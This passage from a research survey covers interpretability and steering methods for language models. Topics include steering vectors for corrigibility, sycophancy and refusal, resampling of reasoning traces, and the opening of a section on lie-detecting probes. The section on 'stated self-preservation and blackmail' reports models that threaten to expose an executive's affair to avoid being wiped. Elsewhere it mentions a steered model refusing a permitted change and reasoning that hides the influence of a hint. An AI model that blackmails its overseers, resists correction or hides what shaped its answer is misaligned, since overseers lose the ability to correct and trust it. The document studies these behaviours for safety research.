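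where $x_{-i}$ is the rest of the prompt and $x_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in that place. The bottom line averages over everything the missing token could have been, weighted by how likely the model finds each possibility. A large score means that the response depended heavily on that particular token. In "Respond in verse", one would expect "verse" to score highly for a poem. The method deliberately ignores the model's internal structure, so it supports no mechanistic claim about which parts wrote the poem.

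*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from one fixed response and estimates how masking parts of the context changes that response's log-probability. Its scores have a sign, so they can show that a word made the response less likely. It passes gradients backwards through the model, which avoids a separate run for every word.

Long responses complicate this, because a word in the prompt can affect the answer by first affecting something the model writes along the way. FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes a chosen span of the output as its target and follows influence back through the model's reasoning tokens. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, object that it takes only a limited number of such steps. Their own method adds up every path. Let $W_{ij}$ be the direct contribution of token $i$ to a later token $j$, which they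 estimate from attention and the information it carries. A contribution through one intermediate token is then an entry of $W^2$, one through two intermediate tokens is an entry of $W^3$, and so on:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how much weight longer paths get, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because each token can influence only later tokens.

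In one example, a model answers a question about a picture in which an officer's cap is the important evidence. Ranking the image's 176 patches by direct contribution puts the cap 164th. Following only the strongest path raises it to 51st, and adding up all the paths, which run through words such as "wearing" and "badge", raises it to 2nd.

Liang and colleagues compared their method with FlashTrace on finding a relevant passage hidden in a long text, where the right answer is known. Their method recovered between 6 and 24 percentage points more of the passage. Most other tasks have no known answer, so researchers delete the highest-ranked tokens and check how quickly the original response becomes improbable. Yuan and colleagues divide by the response's length in this test, which avoids the problem with long prose answers. But the test still measures how probable one fixed response is. An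 attribution could pass it by identifying the words that led the model to write about rivers, even if the researcher wanted to know why it wrote in verse.

### Three heads for six personalities

It is also possible to choose heads without scoring any particular response. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, studied six traits, including flattery, humour and malice. For each, they averaged a model's activations over responses to instructions that called for the trait, and subtracted the average over responses to neutral instructions. This gives a direction in activation space, which they call a persona vector. They then measured how much each head contributed to that direction within its layer:

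$$s_h = v_h \cdot v_{\text{layer}}$$

where $v_h$ is the head's part of the vector and $v_{\text{layer}}$ is the sum over all heads in the layer. The target is therefore a direction inside the network, drawn from many responses.

In both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three heads in a single layer ranked at the top for every trait. A high score shows only that a head's output points in the right direction, so Izawa and colleagues also disabled high-scoring heads in Qwen, beginning with those in this layer. A model judge's ratings of the traits fell sharply, but disabling random heads had no such effect. The answers stayed coherent, and scores on a test of general knowledge held steady.

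Steering these heads also worked better than steering larger parts of the network. Izawa and colleagues compared how strongly each approach could change a trait without making the text incoherent, and steering the three heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions were attempts to increase flattery, malice or hallucination in Llama.

These results come from judging free text, so they are better evidence about open-ended behaviour than a change in the probability of two stored answers. But the same heads control humour, malice and flattery, so locating them doesn't explain what makes a response flattering. That information must be in what the heads write, or in whatever input determines which trait they express. The pattern is also less tidy in larger models, as Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter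 Qwen3 model.

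## Steering vectors scored by multiple choice and by free text

Researchers can also steer a whole layer, without choosing particular heads. They add a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to the layer's activations to push the model towards a behaviour. They can score the same vector's effect on the same model both by multiple choice and on free text. Comparing the two scores comes close to a direct test of what researchers miss when the output space is closed.

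### Building a vector from answer letters

The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It starts from multiple-choice questions. One question tests corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, by asking whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A consents and option B doesn't. The researchers run the model on the question followed by "(A)" and again on the question followed by "(B)", then subtract the activations at the letter B from those at the letter A. They average such differences over hundreds of questions:

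$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(q_i, c_i^{+}) - a(q_i, c_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $c_i^{+}$ is the letter of the option that matches the behaviour, $c_i^{-}$ is the other letter, and $a$ stands for the activations at the answer letter. Steering adds $\alpha v$ at every token after the prompt. A negative strength $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The two runs differ in the letter as well as in what the letter stands for. Suppose the difference is $b + l$ when the matching option is A and $b - l$ when it is B, where $b$ reflects the behaviour and $l$ the letter. If a share $p$ of the matching options are A, the average difference is $b + (2p-1)\,l$. The letter term cancels when $p$ is one half, but when $p$ is 60%, a fifth of it remains in the vector.

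Activations at a single answer letter can affect whole paragraphs. When Panickssery and colleagues filled in an answer and let the model continue, it usually went on to justify that answer, so the activations at the letter seem to carry some information about the position the model has just taken.

### What a change of letter shows

A typical multiple-choice score is the probability of the matching letter as a share of the two letters' combined probability. As with Mary and John, this leaves out everything else the model might have written. The prompt also spells out both options, so the model can pick a corrigible answer without having to compose one. A vector that made the model favour any option beginning with "Yes" would score well on the slang question without affecting how the model responds to correction in general.

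The score depends only on the logit difference $d$ between the two letters. When $\alpha$ is small, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes $d$ by about $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of $d$ with respect to the activations. The vector succeeds on a question if it points even partly along $g$, and many directions do in Llama 2 7B, where each token has 4,096 activations per layer. A free-text answer depends on hundreds of further predictions, each with its own gradient. So a shift from "B" to "A" is evidence that the vector changes which of two written options the model selects, but it doesn't establish whether the vector changes what the model writes.

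Panickssery and colleagues collected both kinds of score for Llama 2 7B Chat. For free text they mostly used held-out questions with the options removed, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 to 10. Each cell gives the scores for strengths of −1, 0 and 1:

| Behaviour | Probability of the matching letter | Free-text rating |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.42, 0.74, 0.89 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20, 0.64, 0.91 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
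| Preference for immediate reward | 0.40, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Sycophancy (flattery) | 0.54, 0.69, 0.62 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |

The refusal vector more than doubled the probability of the letter for the refusing answer but did not change how often or how firmly the model refused in prose. Positive steering with the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the letter for the sycophantic answer but doubled the free-text rating. Scores rose in order for five of the seven behaviours on each test, but only three behaviours showed this pattern on both. The multiple-choice test can therefore miss real effects as well as suggest ones that don't appear in prose.

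Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) give an example of the same gap between multiple-choice and free-text answers in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They told Llama 2 7B Chat never to let users change it, then added the corrigibility vector. When asked to authorise a more formal tone, the model chose "Yes" if the prompt listed the two options. Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". This is one sampled answer to one prompt, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

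They propose four criteria for testing a steering method: the test should use open-ended text, account for the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include the unsteered model. Another of their examples supports the second criterion. They steered the model towards immediate rewards and asked whether it would rather have a car now or a better one in a year. It chose the "latter" option, which looked like a failure. But before steering, none of the ten most likely words had favoured taking the car now. After steering, "immediate" and "latter" each had a probability of 0.39, so a different random seed could have made the intervention look successful.

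Their own test doesn't fully meet the first criterion, because it measures how steering changes the likelihood of answers GPT-4 wrote in advance instead of letting the model write its own. Generative causal mediation similarly scores a stored poem against stored prose.

### Three behaviours, three results

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) reports a larger comparison, using CAA vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). Raj used multiple-choice questions to choose the layer and strength of each intervention, with a limit on how much it could lower the model's scores on three general benchmarks, then fixed these settings before any further tests.

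On new multiple-choice questions, the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 during selection. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and the same was true of vectors from the same questions with the labels shuffled. By the usual standards for a closed task, this is convincing evidence that the directions matter.

For the free-text test, Raj wrote no options and gave each model 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. Each model answered every prompt under negative steering, no steering and positive steering, always taking the most probable next token. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing which model or condition had produced it. These are the average ratings:

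| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as the multiple-choice results predicted. Negative steering weakened refusal, but positive steering did not strengthen it. Hallucination, which here means making things up or accepting a false premise, increased whether Raj steered in the positive or negative direction.

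Raj also tested the same vectors on 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Seven of the eight combinations of model and direction shifted as intended, so the hallucination result is not due to a vector that works only on the questions used to build it. The shifts were only 4 to 9 percentage points, however, and an effect of that size would be hard to see in free text with so few prompts. The rise of 0.22 in the free-text ratings is also small. If two ratings for the same prompt typically differ by about a point, the margin of error is about 0.2. It is therefore safer to conclude that negative steering failed to reduce hallucination than that it made hallucination worse.

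Raj stopped each answer at 2,056 tokens and reran the unfinished ones with a limit of 4,096. Twelve answers, all from Llama 3.1, still hadn't finished. Seven came from negative refusal steering and five from positive hallucination steering, or 29% and 21% of that model's answers in those conditions. A multiple-choice test can't reveal this problem because it measures only the probabilities of two letters. Raj removed the affected prompts from all three conditions before rating. There were too few to change the refusal result, since the average under negative steering would have risen only from 2.25 to about 2.4 even if all seven missing answers had been complete refusals.

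Free text also allows answers that match neither option. When Llama 3.1 was asked how to avoid paying taxes under negative refusal steering, its answer began with a statement that it couldn't provide information on that, then listed several ways to pay less tax. Raj chose this example for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but someone still has to decide whether the answer counts as a refusal.

The limit on side effects also didn't cover free-text answers, since the model picks from given answers on all three protected benchmarks. With the limit set at 3 percentage points, accuracy on school maths problems, where the model has to write out its working, fell by an average of 10 points. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

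### A ranking that mostly carried over

Earlier work was more encouraging. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared CAA with three other ways of building a steering vector, on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. CAA came first on all seven behaviours in multiple choice and on four in free text. On the other three in free text, it came second to a method that uses the weights of a trained classifier. Im and Li conclude that their findings generalise to open-ended text.

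However, a ranking can carry over even when the effects are tiny. Im and Li scored each method by the gap between its ratings under positive and negative steering. CAA had the largest gap on refusal, but it was only 0.4 on a ten-point scale (10 under positive steering and 9.6 under negative). Panickssery and colleagues had measured about 4.6 for the same model without steering, using similar questions and the same rating instructions. Steering in either direction therefore seems to have made the model refuse more, much as steering in both directions increased hallucination in Raj's study.

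The ranking also depends on how one combines the results. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the free-text gap was 1.09 for CAA and 1.65 for the classifier, mostly because the classifier did far better on corrigibility (7.58 against CAA's 2.28).

The two studies' results are compatible, although their conclusions appear to conflict. Im and Li asked which method works best, and they built new vectors from written answers for the free-text test. Raj asked whether a fixed vector, built and tuned on answer letters, moves free text in the intended direction compared with no steering. By Im and Li's measure, Raj's refusal vectors would succeed, with a gap of 0.26, and only hallucination would fail. Testing whether a particular vector controls a particular behaviour requires Raj's comparison with the unsteered model.

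### Reliability from one example to the next

Averages can also mislead within multiple choice. Im and Li looked separately at questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the matching answer. On these, adding the CAA vector lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The overall averages still rose because gains on the other questions outweighed these losses.

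In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for ways to predict such failures, using CAA on 36 two-option datasets. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. One measure of separation is the discriminability index:

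$$d' = \frac{|\bar{k}_{+} - \bar{k}_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_{+}^2 + s_{-}^2)}}$$

where $\bar{k}_{+}$ and $\bar{k}_{-}$ are the average positions of the matching and opposing examples along the vector, and $s_{+}^2$ and $s_{-}^2$ are their variances. A value of 3 means that the averages are three standard deviations apart. Braun suggests that steering fails when no single straight direction represents the behaviour well.

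Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. As with the many circuits that pass the same test, a vector's success doesn't show that it is the direction the model itself uses.

Whether steering works can depend more on the test setting than on the vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge cues in their written reasoning. Vectors from every dataset worked on one set of science questions, including vectors that had no effect on the dataset they came from.

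### Vectors built without an answer letter

A steering vector for free text can be built without multiple-choice answer letters. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three models answer each prompt twice, once with an instruction to show a behaviour and once with an instruction to show its opposite. Because there was no answer letter to read activations from, they tried averaging them over the whole answer, taking them at its last token, and taking them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to write.

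In Llama 3.1 8B, averaging over the answer raised the hallucination rating from 0.26 to 0.98 at the best layer, on a scale from 0 to 1, while using the last token raised it only from 0.25 to 0.39. Steering can therefore increase hallucination in free text, even though Raj's result with the same model was mixed. Hundia and colleagues built their vectors from free text, allowed strengths up to 10 instead of 2, and set no limit on damage to other abilities. But their pairs came from a model instructed to make things up, so the vector may represent playing that role rather than whatever causes hallucination in ordinary use.

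They also tested which findings from multiple choice still hold for free text. Choosing layers by $d'$ still mostly worked. Trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 97% of the best possible improvement in multiple choice, and 90% to 100% in free text, depending on where they read the activations. Predicting individual results did not carry over. They made these predictions by feeding each steered answer back into the unsteered model and checking which side of the midpoint its activations fell on. In multiple choice, the correlation with whether steering had worked was between 0.92 and 1.00 for three of the five behaviours. In free text, it varied widely between behaviours and models. They suggest that some of what looks well understood about steering may look that way because multiple choice is simple.

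Even a vector built from free text may not work on a different kind of writing. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors for 36 writing styles. They built and tuned each vector on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used it on summaries and emails. Headings and second-person narration transferred poorly, while tweet style became stronger. Summaries lost more of their intended style than emails did. But different judges, using different scales, scored the short questions and the longer tasks, so some of the apparent loss may come from the change of judge.

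Rhyme and screenplays were among the hardest styles to produce, while bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest. Subbiah and colleagues point out that rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, whereas a steering vector pushes equally at every token.

### When the judge is wrong

All the free-text ratings in these studies come from model judges. Hundia and colleagues warn that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a judge may score as the target behaviour, for example by counting nonsense as hallucination. They therefore had the judge rate fluency too, and rejected any combination of layer and strength with fewer than 29 reasonably fluent answers out of 32.

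This kind of error could explain Raj's hallucination result. Suppose steering in either direction turned a few answers into nonsense, the judge gave those answers the maximum score of 4, and the rest stayed at the unsteered average of 1.86. If about one answer in ten were nonsense, the average would rise to 2.08. Raj removed answers that never ended but didn't test fluency separately or compare the judge's ratings with people's. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the ratings alone can't rule it out.

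A judge's agreement with people on one behaviour also doesn't guarantee agreement on another. For short questions, Subbiah and colleagues used a judge that had matched human ratings of malice, sycophancy and hallucination, but they applied it to styles such as onomatopoeia and old-time radio. Rating instructions can also mislead anyone who reads only the label, because a high score may mean the opposite of what the label suggests. Im and Li used instructions that give 10 for "survival instinct" to a model that is happy to be switched off, and 10 for "wealth seeking" to one with no interest in wealth.

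Asking the judge to compare two answers may be more reliable than asking for a score. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) shows the judge a steered and an unsteered output in random order and asks which has more of a quality chosen at random from two opposites, such as happy and sad. A judge that always picks the first output, or the stranger one, therefore doesn't make the steering method look more effective.

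*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) supplements its free-text results with two-option questions from TruthfulQA, scored by which letter has the higher logit. This test needs no judge, so judge bias can't affect it, but Raj's hallucination vectors passed the same kind of test on the same benchmark and still failed to control what the models wrote.

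## Reasoning models: explaining a distribution of reasoning traces

Steering experiments usually treat everything a model writes as the outcome. In a reasoning model, most of the text is a step on the way to the outcome. Such a model writes a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each sampled token changes the later ones, so the same question can produce very different traces. The probability of an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over all of them:

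$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

where $r$ is a trace. Even a perfect account of every forward pass behind one trace would not explain why the model answers correctly 60% of the time, since its other traces use other words and perhaps other methods. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that causal claims about reasoning should therefore concern the distribution of traces. Nobody can list that distribution, but a researcher can cut a trace at one sentence, regenerate the rest many times with and without it, and compare where the traces end up.

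### Importance and resilience

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and illustrates it with the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit stands for four binary digits, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In the trace examined, the model first arrived at 20, then in sentence 13 proposed converting the number to decimal, which led it to 19. In the regenerated traces, accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, misses this rise because the model has only proposed the conversion at that point.

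Let $S_i$ be the original sentence and $T_i$ the one the model writes in its place when it regenerates from that point. Let $A$ be the final answer when $S_i$ stays and $A'$ the answer when it doesn't. The importance of the sentence is

$$I(S_i) = D\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only the traces in which the new sentence means something different, which a small language model judges. Without this condition, a sentence that the model almost always writes would seem unimportant, because the model would keep replacing it with itself.

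The removed idea can also reappear later in different words. When it does, Macar and colleagues cut the trace again at that point and regenerate from there. Resilience is the number of times the idea reappears before it stays away. They also calculate a stricter measure of importance, using only traces in which the idea never reappears.

Here is an example with invented numbers. With the sentence kept, 80 of 100 traces end in the right answer. The researcher then regenerates 100 traces from just before it:

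| Regenerated traces counted | Right | Wrong | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.22 |
| The 60 that continue with a different idea | 18 | 42 | 0.58 |
| The 40 in which the original idea never returns | 2 | 38 | 1.34 |

The sentence looks six times as important in the last row as in the first. But some of that increase could be misleading. A model that has already gone badly wrong may be less likely to return to a good idea, so the last row may over-represent traces that were failing for other reasons. Cutting again where the idea returns, instead of discarding those traces, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

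Bogdan and colleagues applied the basic measure to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They chose ten competition maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. With 100 continuations per sentence and an average of 144 sentences per trace, analysing one trace takes roughly 30 million tokens. Sentences containing plans or expressions of doubt influenced the answer more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. They call the most influential sentences thought anchors. The older test, which forces an immediate answer, ranked calculations highest. The two results are compatible if a plan largely determines which calculations follow.

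### Stated self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues used the stricter measure on a scenario that Lynch and colleagues designed in 2025. A model called Alex handles a company's email and learns that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 p.m. Some models in this role threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, and their traces contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival". A reader would naturally take such a statement as the reason for the threat.

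The researchers tested four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the continuations into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements of self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any sentence type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about 3 percentage points. Inserting extra statements of self-preservation also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, mattered more, although all sentence types had looked about equally important under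 the basic measure.

Under the labelling instructions, a plan that emphasised survival counted as self-preservation, so the strongest self-preservation sentences should not have ended up in the "plan" category.

The result is good evidence that these sentences don't drive the blackmail, but much weaker evidence that self-preservation doesn't contribute to it. Every regenerated trace starts from the same prompt, which tells the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to pursue its goals. If a motive comes from the prompt or from training, deleting a sentence that states it leaves the motive in place. Macar and colleagues describe this as a null finding and acknowledge that a model's internal representations may not match its text. They still count it as evidence against the motive, because in a complicated scenario a model often has to write its goals down to use them.

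### Edits by hand and edits by resampling

Earlier studies often tested reasoning by inserting a handwritten sentence into the trace. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling, in which they generated many possible next sentences from the model and chose one with the intended meaning, so that the edit was something the model might have written itself. They inserted doubts, ethical concerns, alternatives and similar thoughts that might discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other models or from the same model's other traces mostly had effects near zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail.

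The model's immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, it changed its plan after 65% of handwritten insertions and 67% of resampled ones, and ignored 25% and 11%, respectively. On maths problems, by contrast, it ignored more resampled insertions (32%) than handwritten ones (9%). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

The resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. One of them, "However, that's speculative", responds to a particular plan for using Kyle's passcode, while a handwritten one like "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost any claim. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a sentence works better because the model would have written it or because it fits the argument.

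Handwritten edits can also fail because models correct them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to the traces of nine models, including wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each model continued eight times from each altered trace, and the models usually still reached the right answer. The study used only problems that every model had already solved, so this result overstates their robustness on hard problems.

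A model may respond to an edit even if its final answer doesn't change. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more common straight after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one trace, the model wrote that the inserted text was about slavery while its problem was about a two-digit number. When the opening of an unrelated train of thought was inserted early in a logic problem, adding "Wait" after it raised the recovery rate by 21 percentage points. The wrong step may have had an effect that a later correction cancelled out, and comparing final answers would miss both the effect and the correction.

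The most consistently harmful edit was a paraphrase that kept the meaning. It removed much of the hedging, cutting the share of sentences expressing doubt from 15% to about 7%. The models continued in the same confident style, and seven of the nine wrote shorter traces. An explanation that keeps only the logical content of each sentence would leave out something that affects the answer.

### Influences that the trace never mentions

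Regenerating text can reveal an influence even when no sentence states it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often, and for each they picked a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then did a form of activation patching with sentences instead of activations: they gave the model the question without the hint, supplied the first few sentences of that trace, and let it finish 100 times.

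The model gave the hinted answer more often as it was given more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence contained the hint's effect, so a search for one dishonest sentence would probably fail. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces, so part of the effect may be that the model reconsiders less.

For a study of hiring, they had Qwen3 8B decide whether to interview candidates whose names suggested different genders and ethnicities. They generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, regenerated once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings, rather than regenerating a few traces many times. This takes less compute per trace and measures the effect of a type of sentence across many contexts. "But the question is whether to interview" and close variants raised the chance of a yes for all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 percentage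 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

They also compared traces for names suggesting a Black woman and a White man. Sentences that encouraged a yes tended to be more common for the group the decisions were known to favor, although the correlation was modest (0.25). A separate regression attributed an average of 78% of the difference in decisions to which kinds of sentence appeared.

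### A closed ending to an open trace

Traces can take any form in these experiments, but each one ends in a maths answer, a letter, a yes or no, or one of six categories. The importance formula needs a list of possible outcomes like these to compare the two distributions. It would count two blackmail emails with different demands as the same outcome. To explain why a story turned out sad, a researcher would again need a judge to decide which stories are sad.

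Bogdan and colleagues also measure how much more often a later sentence, or one with the same meaning, appears when an earlier sentence stays in the trace. In a problem about page numbers, keeping "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a later decision to recheck every step by 0.32. This measure doesn't require a final answer, but its target is still one sentence from one trace, much as the verse experiments compared stored poems.

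Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, make fuller use of closed-ended final answers. At every sixteenth token of a trace, they generate 16 continuations and count how often each answer appears, which shows how support shifts between answers. In one trace, the most common answer was 12 at first and 18 later. A measure of uncertainty alone could look the same if the shift had gone the other way.

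They studied sixteen models on four sets of questions. Traces from one model on one set varied more than the averages did across models or sets. The point at which an answer settled, as a fraction of the trace, had a standard deviation of 0.32 within a model and question set, compared with 0.16 between models. A single trace is therefore a poor guide to how a model usually reaches its answers. Their counts of how often the leading answer changes are less reliable. With 16 samples, the estimated share of an answer whose true share is one half has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so two evenly matched answers would often swap places by chance.

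### From sentences to attention heads

Finding that a sentence is important identifies a cause in the text, but a mechanistic claim must also identify the parts of the network involved. Bogdan and colleagues took a step towards such a claim by looking for "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads tended to attend to the same sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Sentences that received more attention from them also had somewhat more influence on later sentences, with an average correlation of 0.22.

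To test whether the heads matter, they disabled groups of them and ran the model 16 times on each of 32 problems:

| Heads disabled (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49% | 53% |
| 512 | 28% | 37% |

The unaltered model scored 64%. Disabling 512 receiver heads lowered the score more than disabling 512 other heads in the same layers. The difference is statistically significant, but disabling the other heads caused most of the same damage. Disabling over a quarter of the heads is also a crude intervention that doesn't test whether receiver heads carry the influence of any particular sentence, such as the proposal to convert to decimal.

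A third experiment blocked every head from attending to one sentence and measured the change in the model's predictions for each later sentence. In the base-16 trace, sentence 12 is about whether a leading zero might affect the count. Blocking attention to it strongly affected the predictions for sentence 66, which attributes the discrepancy to leading zeros. This links the two sentences through attention but doesn't identify which heads are involved, because all of them were blocked at once. The results agreed only loosely with resampling (an average correlation of 0.20), partly because blocking measures direct influence, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

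### Does the text or the hidden state carry the reasoning?

If the important computation happens in activations that the text reflects poorly, sentences are the wrong unit of analysis. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) separates three explanations of why reasoning helps. The benefit could come from the written steps, from the changing hidden states (the activations), or simply from the extra computation that comes with a longer answer. Most experiments change all three together. Asking a model to reason in writing, for example, gives it more text, different activations and more forward passes.

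Wang argues that researchers should study hidden states by default. Models often omit information from their traces that influenced their answers, and probes can predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has written out the reasoning. Steering a few internal features can also improve accuracy without any written steps. Wang cites one experiment in favour of the third explanation, in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of reasoning on some tasks.

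Wang also compared methods based on each explanation at equal computational cost:

| Task | Best method | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K-Platinum) | Hidden states | 1.9 points |
| Questions across several documents (HotpotQA) | Written steps | 2.3 points |
| Competition maths (MATH) | Extra computation | 3.4 points |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

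On school maths, preserving the relevant hidden states while corrupting the text did 4.9 points better than the reverse. On HotpotQA it did 1.9 points worse, but Wang had made success on that task depend on a written plan for finding documents. The differences are small and their direction changes with the task, so the results support Wang's warning against assuming that text is the reasoning more strongly than they support a general preference for hidden states. Wang accepts that this default would have to change if studies with matched computation repeatedly found that editing text had stronger effects than editing hidden states, or that extra computation alone recovered the gains.

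Other evidence for hidden states also has limits. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted as many steps as they could from correct traces without losing the answer, and on average kept less than a third. Probes on the activations could tell essential steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time, before the model had written what came next, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, was right at most 60% of the time. But the study included only problems that the models usually failed without a trace, so they still needed the remaining text. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, found that activations identify the type of reasoning step better than word counts do. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the same text, so the activations may just capture what the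 text expresses more fully than word counts do.

Written reasoning can change what a system does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested this on a robot-control model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. The model succeeded in 97.3% of attempts with a correct instruction and 11.5% with a corrupted one. Supplying the correct reasoning alongside the corrupted instruction raised success to 59.3%. The researchers had predicted an almost complete recovery, so the text carried much of the information but less than they expected.

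Resampling can't settle the dispute because replacing a sentence also replaces everything the network computed while processing it. In an ordinary transformer, the prompt and the tokens so far fully determine the activations. A large effect therefore shows that something at that point in the trace matters, but not whether it is the sentence's meaning or a computation that its words don't express. Separating the two requires an intervention that changes the activations but not the text, or the text but not the activations.

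Some newer models reason without writing words, so there is no sentence to cut. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes one such design, Coconut, in which the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, study such models by patching the cache of keys and values that attention heads read from earlier positions. In two GPT-2 models that did arithmetic, the information that changed the answer travelled mainly through the stored values at the later, wordless positions. In capable models with 8 billion parameters, it travelled through the part of the cache that holds the prompt, or through the whole cache.

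## Lie detectors trained on labelled statements and used on free behaviour

Resampling a trace or patching a head tests what caused an output, but a lie detector only has to separate deceptive outputs from honest ones. A probe might be enough for that. Researchers can train it on short statements with known labels and then run it on whatever a model writes. The best-known example is a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety group Apollo Research published in 2025.

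### From paired statements to an alarm

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes training pairs that put the same factual statement under two system prompts, one honest and one dishonest. The researchers supply the statement as the model's response instead of letting the model write one. They also ignore the last five tokens, so the probe might read activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the statement true or false. Because the statement is the same in both halves of a pair, the probe has to rely on how the system prompt changes the activations.

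The probe is a logistic regression with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. It gives each token $t$ a score based on the activations $a_t$ at one layer, and a higher score means that the dishonest prompt is more likely. A free-form response $y$ has many tokens and no label for each, so the usual method averages their scores:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot a_t + b)$$

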